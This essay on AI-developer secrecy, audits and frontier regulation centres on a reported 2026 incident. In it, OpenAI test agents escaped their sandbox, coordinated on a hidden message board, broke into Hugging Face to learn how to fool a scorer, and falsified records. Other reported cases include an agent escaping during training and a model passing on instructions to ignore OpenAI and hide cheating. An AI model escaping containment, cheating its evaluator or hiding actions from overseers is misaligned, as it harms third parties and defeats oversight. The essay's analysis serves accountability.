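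Some of these reasons for secrecy deserve more weight than others. Publishing instructions for an attack endangers the public. Disclosing a trade secret mainly affects the company and its investors, although a company that had to give away its methods might invest less in them. Wan and colleagues also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, but the public has little reason to protect companies from those lawsuits.

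IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM has less to lose, since it estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a small sum compared with the cost of frontier models. A better test of the security argument is what companies disclose about protecting their weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies described their measures. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all.

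The case for secrecy is much stronger when attackers could use the information. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and they did not disclose their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies are moving their own systems to such encryption and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

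AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their statement, and they justified continuing by citing an essay published earlier that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

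Her argument also implies that if others are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods only gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems. That time is valuable, but the secrecy also prevents the public from checking the companies' assurances. Without the methods, independent cryptographers can't verify the claim that the threat isn't immediate, and without the dates, nobody outside can confirm that the companies told the government promptly.

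Anthropic took a different approach with a separate set of findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newer encryption standards. According to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, the company privately showed its work to several cryptographers in November and published it later that month. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of respected specialists, then reported that the work did not break any deployed standard in practice. The proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks. The group was responding to days of alarmed speculation, and the public could rely on its assessment without following the mathematics. No independent group has published a comparable assessment of the weaknesses that remain secret.

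## What stays inside the company: the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and Anthropic found their secret weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, and outsiders rarely hear about such tests. Someone who has read every published document about a developer's models and tried every product still can't normally see:

- unreleased models, including prototypes that the company never plans to sell
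- training runs, with the faults that appear along the way
- internal deployment, which is the company's use of its models for its own work, such as writing code
- activity logs, which record what the models did and often the reasoning they wrote out as they did it
- tests that failed or went wrong
- the reasons for safety decisions, such as why somebody let a test continue after a warning

Outsiders may not know that information is missing. Someone reading a system card can notice that the company left out a test result, but they can't ask about an accident involving a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. In July 2026 such an accident damaged another company, and a good deal of this information then became public.

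### The break-in

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks step by step by operating other software. To see everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, relying on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped that environment, communicated with each other without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

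An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests.

News reports often said the agents had "gone rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the phrase in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. A full investigation would therefore need to examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour.

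### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

The first signs came two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in an internal software service, turning it into an improvised message board. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

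On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test and found the agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its account of that day.

The agents then overloaded the software service, which failed late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. An inspector who had interviewed only those leaders on 6 July would have received an honest but badly incomplete answer. To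 learn more, the inspector would have had to read the logs or talk to the right junior staff.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

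### The week when OpenAI did not know

The agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had automated monitors for its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

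On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were by then breaking into its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also come across the address of an OpenAI server. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Until then, Hugging Face had been unable to identify the intruder from its records of the intrusion, and OpenAI had not checked its records of the agents to see where they had been.

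OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, a term that suggested the model would soon reach customers. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said this model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The public first learned in early August, from OpenAI staff speaking at the security conference Black Hat, that the activity had begun in May. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and a small group of outside researchers published their own report the same day.

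### How the outside investigation worked

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their procedure in unusual detail.

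The two sides first agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their misbehaviour. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed earlier for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later.

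The investigators were due to spend two days working at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This material had gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

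To find out how complete the transcripts were, they chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This method is good because it doesn't rely on the company's word that it has handed everything over. But it would not have revealed agents that misbehaved without using the board.

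The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not send questions to the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. Cutting off access was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it left the investigators able to read what the model had done but not to test how it would behave if, for example, its instructions were slightly different.

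METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They needed it because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

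OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and general terms of the investigation. The investigators' safeguard was a statement at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In one such note, they say OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained the main model. Readers have to take the investigators' word that any other removals don't matter to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

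### What the public learned from it

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given no number in its own report but confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

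Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the required answers by the time they attacked, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. People had assumed a different motive. In July a security researcher quoted by WVPE compared the agents to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. OpenAI also describes the effort to fool the scorer in its summary, but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

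The difference affects what a developer should do next. It can hide the answers better if agents want to steal them, but if agents want to disguise how they got the answers, it also has to protect the logs, on which any later investigation will depend. Agents had successfully falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious experiments. In the reasoning that the investigators examined, the agents talked about altering their transcripts to deceive the scorer, never to deceive people. The investigators might have missed subtler falsification.

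The agents also often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others.

The two reports published on 26 August cover rather different ground:

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
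| Main period covered | May to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Number of agents in the attack | Not given | About 700 |
| Instructions to the agents | Exact wording not given | Described in general terms |
| Missed warnings and OpenAI's response | Covered | Outside the scope |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Outside the scope |
| How training contributed | Covered | Outside the scope |
| Planned safety improvements | Covered | Outside the scope |

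The public has little besides OpenAI's own account of the last four subjects. The company hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were assisting its lawyers. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check it.

OpenAI makes two important claims that nobody independent has checked. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that in a later version of the test, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT. OpenAI designed the tests behind both claims after it knew what had gone wrong. It says it tuned its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors might do worse against something new.

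OpenAI's account of the training is easier to believe because it is more damaging to the company. Its staff reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the environment's limits had both become more common as the run went on. Some agents had received high rewards for cheating, so the training had probably encouraged it.

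METR would like outside investigators to study such questions themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them. For more thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the data and retraining to see which parts caused the behaviour. The three visitors had only six days and a fixed set of transcripts, so they could not do either.

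### Whether it was a good precedent

The investigators thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let its staff talk to them during a crisis. The investigators say each extra visit substantially deepened their understanding, so earlier drafts would have been considerably worse without those visits.

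Critics focused on who had set the terms of the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* argued that OpenAI had dictated them and that the public might still not have the full story. OpenAI responded that it had invited the researchers into its offices. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days and the reliance on unreliable AI analysts, and made similar complaints about OpenAI's newer agreements with outside assessors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation as the only external one and uses its limits to show that what authority an auditor should have is still unresolved.

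The extra visits support both sides. When the investigators ran seriously short of time and data, OpenAI gave them more, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI could have refused, and the public would then have had a report based on two days' work and 285 transcripts. Investigators who hope to be invited in after the next accident also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Nothing in the report suggests that this softened its findings, and it openly describes its own weaknesses.

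The critics' strongest objection is to the investigation's scope. Its seven questions concern what the agents did and leave out the questions about staff that could most embarrass OpenAI, such as why they let the test continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July. The investigation provides strong evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour, but almost none about how well the company supervised them. It is fair to call the investigation independent on the agents' behaviour, as long as nobody takes it as a verdict on OpenAI's supervision.

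### Other incidents

OpenAI published all this voluntarily, since California's law on frontier AI did not require it to report the incident, as Goyal and colleagues explain. But in early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

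On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports. In one, an unreleased model had passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how common the behaviour is.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint puts the number OpenAI had publicly reported at 27. The complaint also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its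 security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. A month earlier, the company had said it expected staff to pause activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they could show the alerts were false.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, that every major AI lab had found similar behaviour, and that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A company can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone. But if both counts use the same definition, OpenAI left more than 50 incidents out of its public reports, and outsiders cannot tell whether those were trivial or as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

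## The case for watching a few developers closely

OpenAI could decide whether outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in and how much they saw. Supporters of closer oversight want specialists to examine frontier developers regularly, and some want the law to require it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Only a few companies train the most capable models.
2. Much of what makes these models risky happens inside the companies, often before release.
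3. If something goes wrong, other people suffer most of the harm.
4. The companies have reasons to understate problems, and the public cannot check.
5. Specialists with access can find what the public cannot, at an acceptable cost.

The argument predates most of the evidence for it. Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a version of it in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so regulators could see what the companies were building, and ways to enforce the standards. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a Georgetown University study of governance proposals, uses the paper as its academic example.

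### How few companies there are

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips. The table shows the computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
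| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). It plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to the same filing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Few newcomers can raise such sums. Five to ten American companies are at the frontier, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan,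 *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

Some measures make the industry look less concentrated. In July 2026 no provider had a fifth of the usage of frontier models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains. That means there were at least six providers, which is still few enough to inspect. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares:

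HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is the sum of the companies' squared shares, so four equal companies have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equal companies that would produce it, which is 4 in this example and about 28 for AI models in general. But the figure of 28 is based on counts of business relationships, and the paper says that counting revenue would probably show more concentration. Many companies also supply models without training any of the best ones.

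Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the same five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow quickly. A rich newcomer could rent or redirect some of the rest, so a regulator would need to keep its list of companies up to date. The regulator could start with the companies that own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI found, so a newcomer would probably have to rent from one of them or be one of them.

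### Open-weight models and developers out of reach

Companies behind the frontier catch up within months and often let anyone download their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score as an open-weight model on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap for Chinese models could widen to nine months because the United States has tightened controls on chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

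Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a serious problem for this argument. Suppose an inspector finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased Claude model and Anthropic adds safeguards. A few months after Claude's release, people may be able to download a model with the same ability from a company that American inspectors have no power to enter, and then remove its safeguards. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may be more drawn to cheap models than most users are, but Uren also points out that its records miss companies that run the models on their own machines.

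Supporters can reply that the delay is useful. Inspectors at the leading developers would learn what other companies' models will soon be able to do, so hospitals, banks and software makers could prepare. They might get more than 93 days' warning, because Raschka counts from the closed model's release, and its developer may have had the ability in private for some time before that. The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A lone criminal could not run it on a laptop, but could still rent the chips.

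Monitoring the frontier can therefore give warning of a danger but can't contain it for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier, and they suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

### What happens before release

Anthropic uses most of its computing power for things its customers never see. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. This spending shows how much activity an outsider would miss by testing only the finished product, though it doesn't measure how dangerous that activity is.

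Some of the dangers have little to do with any particular model, so tests of a single released model would not reveal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Another company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can act skilfully on its own and the other has unpublished information about biological weapons.

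Many people would rather regulate the uses of AI, but this would catch only some problems. A bank that lets a model reject loan applications is better placed than the developer to check for unfair decisions. But a model can also cause harm while its developer is testing it internally, as in the Hugging Face break-in. And if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can do little to detect or correct it.

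Rules on use can also reach much further than their supporters expect. HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This shows that legislators can draft such rules badly, but they could also draft narrower ones. The case for examining developers' internal work is strongest for faults that arise in training, research and security, and weaker for decisions that a bank or hospital makes with the finished product.

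### Who suffers the harm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that people outside the companies bear most of the consequences of frontier AI but have little ability to examine or contest it. Hugging Face, for example, was not running OpenAI's test and had no say in its safeguards. A fault in a widely used model could affect far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare large AI developers to large banks because one successful attack on a model that hundreds of millions of people use could cause failures throughout the economy.

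Developers would pay for some of any damage they caused. American law already requires them to take reasonable care, victims can sue, and a bad accident could drive customers away. If a company expected to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a good reason to prevent that harm even if no one were watching.

An AI developer probably expects to pay for only part of the damage an accident would cause. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and the accident would cause a loss *L*. The precaution is worthwhile for society if *c* is less than *dL*, but a company that expects to pay only a share *s* of the loss saves money only if *c* is less than *sdL*. For example, a $40 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point prevents $100 million in damage on average. A company that expects to pay 30% of the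 damage would save only $30 million, so taking the precaution would lose it $10 million on average.

A company may pay for only a small share of the harm its models cause, because victims can't prove which model harmed them or because the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Insurers might insist on precautions, but Brundage and colleagues point out that some exclude harms from AI altogether. Stronger liability would help, and it would work better if outsiders could establish what a company knew before an accident.

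### Reasons to understate problems

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight and that confidentiality agreements stopped the employees from speaking publicly. OpenAI replied that safety was essential to its business and that 92% of the 500 largest American companies would not use its tools if they were unsafe. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reported both the letter and the reply.

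OpenAI's reply is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or leaked files, but weaker for faults that harm somebody else or appear only in internal tests. Competition to release models quickly can also put pressure on safety teams to approve a release early or test less, according to Brundage and colleagues. A careless company can make customers the same promises as a careful one while spending less on safety.

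*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over two years. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but the Future of Life Institute's review found the same pattern. Because a company can weaken a promise openly and for good reasons, this pattern is only indirect evidence that the companies hide problems.

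However, companies don't hide everything. OpenAI disclosed that it had probably rewarded its agents for cheating, and developers have repeatedly reported embarrassing behaviour by their own models. But outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how much is missing.

The outsiders who know a developer best often have a stake in its success. Amazon and Google, for example, invest in Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Universities are more independent but have far fewer resources. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion article calling for independent research institutes, reports that nearly 70% of new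 AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

### What specialists can find, and at what cost

Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside review can help, though the developers had agreed to the testing. The Hugging Face investigators also learned things that the public could not have, including the reason for the attack.

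But specialists can miss things, and their approval may give people too much confidence. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing, divide audits into four levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. So a clean report from today's auditors would mean that they had found no problem in what they examined, but a determined company could still have hidden something from them.

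Inspections would be cheap compared with what the companies spend. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the company's $50 billion computing budget for 2026. A hundred times as much would still be less than a tenth of one per cent. The larger burdens are delayed releases, engineers' time and the risk that a visitor leaks a secret. Nobody has measured these well for AI, but companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms.

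If inspection is voluntary, careless companies can avoid it while careful ones bear the expense. This is an argument for making inspection compulsory, and lawmakers would then have to decide which companies to cover.

### Regulating models or companies

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A later version covered only models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million. Such a rule suited a period when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that during that period regulators could track companies' chips and energy and roughly predict what a new model could do.

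Training compute has become a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations to train, while DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 1/120 as many. Yet the two models scored 147.4 and 146.5 on Epoch's index of ability. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and DeepSeek had almost five more months to improve its methods, but a compute threshold that covers Grok 4 and misses DeepSeek-V3.2 does not measure danger very well.

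It's also hard to decide what to count. Developers use models to write training data for other models, restart failed training runs from earlier checkpoints, and try methods that turn out not to work. A law would have to say which of these operations count toward the finished model. Companies would then have a reason to arrange their work to stay just below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies. Their example law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who planned to in the current one. It could address the company's security, internal deployment and decision-making as well as its models. It also wouldn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

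Two imaginary companies show the difference:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $3 billion | $400 million |
| Covered by a limit of 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes |
| Covered by a limit of $1 billion | Yes | No |

Company A's largest run is the same size as Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5. The company could spend its $3 billion on reinforcement learning, experiments and hundreds of smaller models without crossing the limit on operations. Company B is plausible too. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $167 million, which keeps the company's spending well under $1 billion.

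Company A probably deserves more attention, because it does more of the work in which new dangers appear. A law that applied to any company over either limit would cover both companies. It could still miss a third kind of company, one efficient enough to train an excellent model with little computing power or money. Given the DeepSeek figures, this seems a real possibility, and a regulator would need some power to add such a company to its list.

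A developer might also try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting itself into several smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious among so few companies. Covering only models with dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing rules for frontier AI largely agree on methods, such as risk assessment, but disagree on what to govern.

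### Entrenchment and capture

Rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. An inspection that cost $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a $50 billion budget, 2% of a $1 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore set the threshold for inspection high enough to exempt small companies. A company with a budget just below $1 billion might then avoid growing, though at that size inspection costs little compared with competing for chips.

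Voluntary audits could also entrench large firms. Brundage and colleagues hope that governments and big customers will prefer audited developers, making audits a normal part of entering the market. A small company might then need an audit to win contracts even if the law exempted it. Large developers are also trying to shape the rules. ARI (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Not every rule they support is meant to entrench them, and the danger of entrenchment is much greater with licences, which can keep a rival out altogether, than with inspections and reports.

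Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A White House proposal, reported in May 2026, would create a working group of executives and officials to develop ways of vetting new models. Hatheway criticised it because the companies would help design their own oversight. She made a similar complaint about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. The Center relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Most people able to assess frontier models work for the developers, so any inspectorate would have to recruit from the companies it inspects.

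Another proposal would give the industry an even larger role. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to the federal courts. Lawfare's article argues that careful design can guard against both capture and excessive rules. But appeals by companies mainly guard against excessive rules, because a company has no reason to appeal against a regulator that is too lenient. Protection against capture would therefore depend on the supervising agency and on how much the public could see.

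The risk that a company will capture its monitors is a good reason to have several monitors with different sources of funding, and to let them publish their disagreements. Leaving developers alone would not solve the problem, because without any inspection the company's view already prevails.

### Harms from ordinary use

Inspectors who focus on stolen model weights and biological weapons may pay too little attention to the harm that chatbots do every day. For example, GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of people, and no cyberattack was involved. Hatheway complains that federal testing concentrates on national security and neglects privacy and the quality of public information.

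Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover such harms, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. An inspector could check whether a company had tested for flattery and what it did with the results. But an inspector at OpenAI would learn little about how an insurer uses ChatGPT to handle claims, or what a school does with pupils' chats. Consumer, privacy and discrimination laws would still have to deal with those cases, and governments that devote all their AI expertise to a few developers will enforce those laws badly.

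### Who watches the monitors

The people who would do the monitoring are a small group themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including Anderljung, Ball and Ramakrishnan, three people from METR, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, whose organisation's figures support much of the case for concentration. The paper says that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, and experts in a new field naturally know each other. But if the group shares a mistaken idea about which dangers matter, few qualified people outside it could correct the mistake.

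Governments can be unaccountable monitors too. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't know what standard to meet, and the public can't tell whether officials are responding to a real danger, following a political preference or favouring a competitor.

A monitor that can stop a release should have to publish its criteria, explain its decisions and allow appeals. One that can only inspect and report has less power to abuse, and others can challenge its conclusions if it publishes its methods and as much of the evidence as security allows. Most of the argument for watching developers supports the power to inspect and report. Justifying the power to block a release also requires arguing that officials with the same information would make better decisions than the company.

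## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can only report on what a company lets them examine. In the case of GPT-4o's flattery, each further kind of access would have helped to answer a new question:

| What the auditor can examine | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the model flatter people? |
| Output probabilities | How likely was it to flatter on the occasions when it didn't? |
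| Internal activity and weights | Does its internal activity track the user's opinions even when its answers look neutral? Would a little retraining make it flatter again? |
| Training data, logs and staff | Which reward taught it to flatter, and who noticed before the launch? |

The first level is black-box access. The second, grey-box access, adds output probabilities and limited views of the model's internal activity. The third, white-box access, covers the weights and everything else inside the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the fourth level "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The first three levels are cumulative, but Brundage and colleagues treat the fourth as separate, since a company could open its records to an auditor without giving any access to the model.

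Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a product's logs and system prompts but cannot see inside the model. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

### Outputs only

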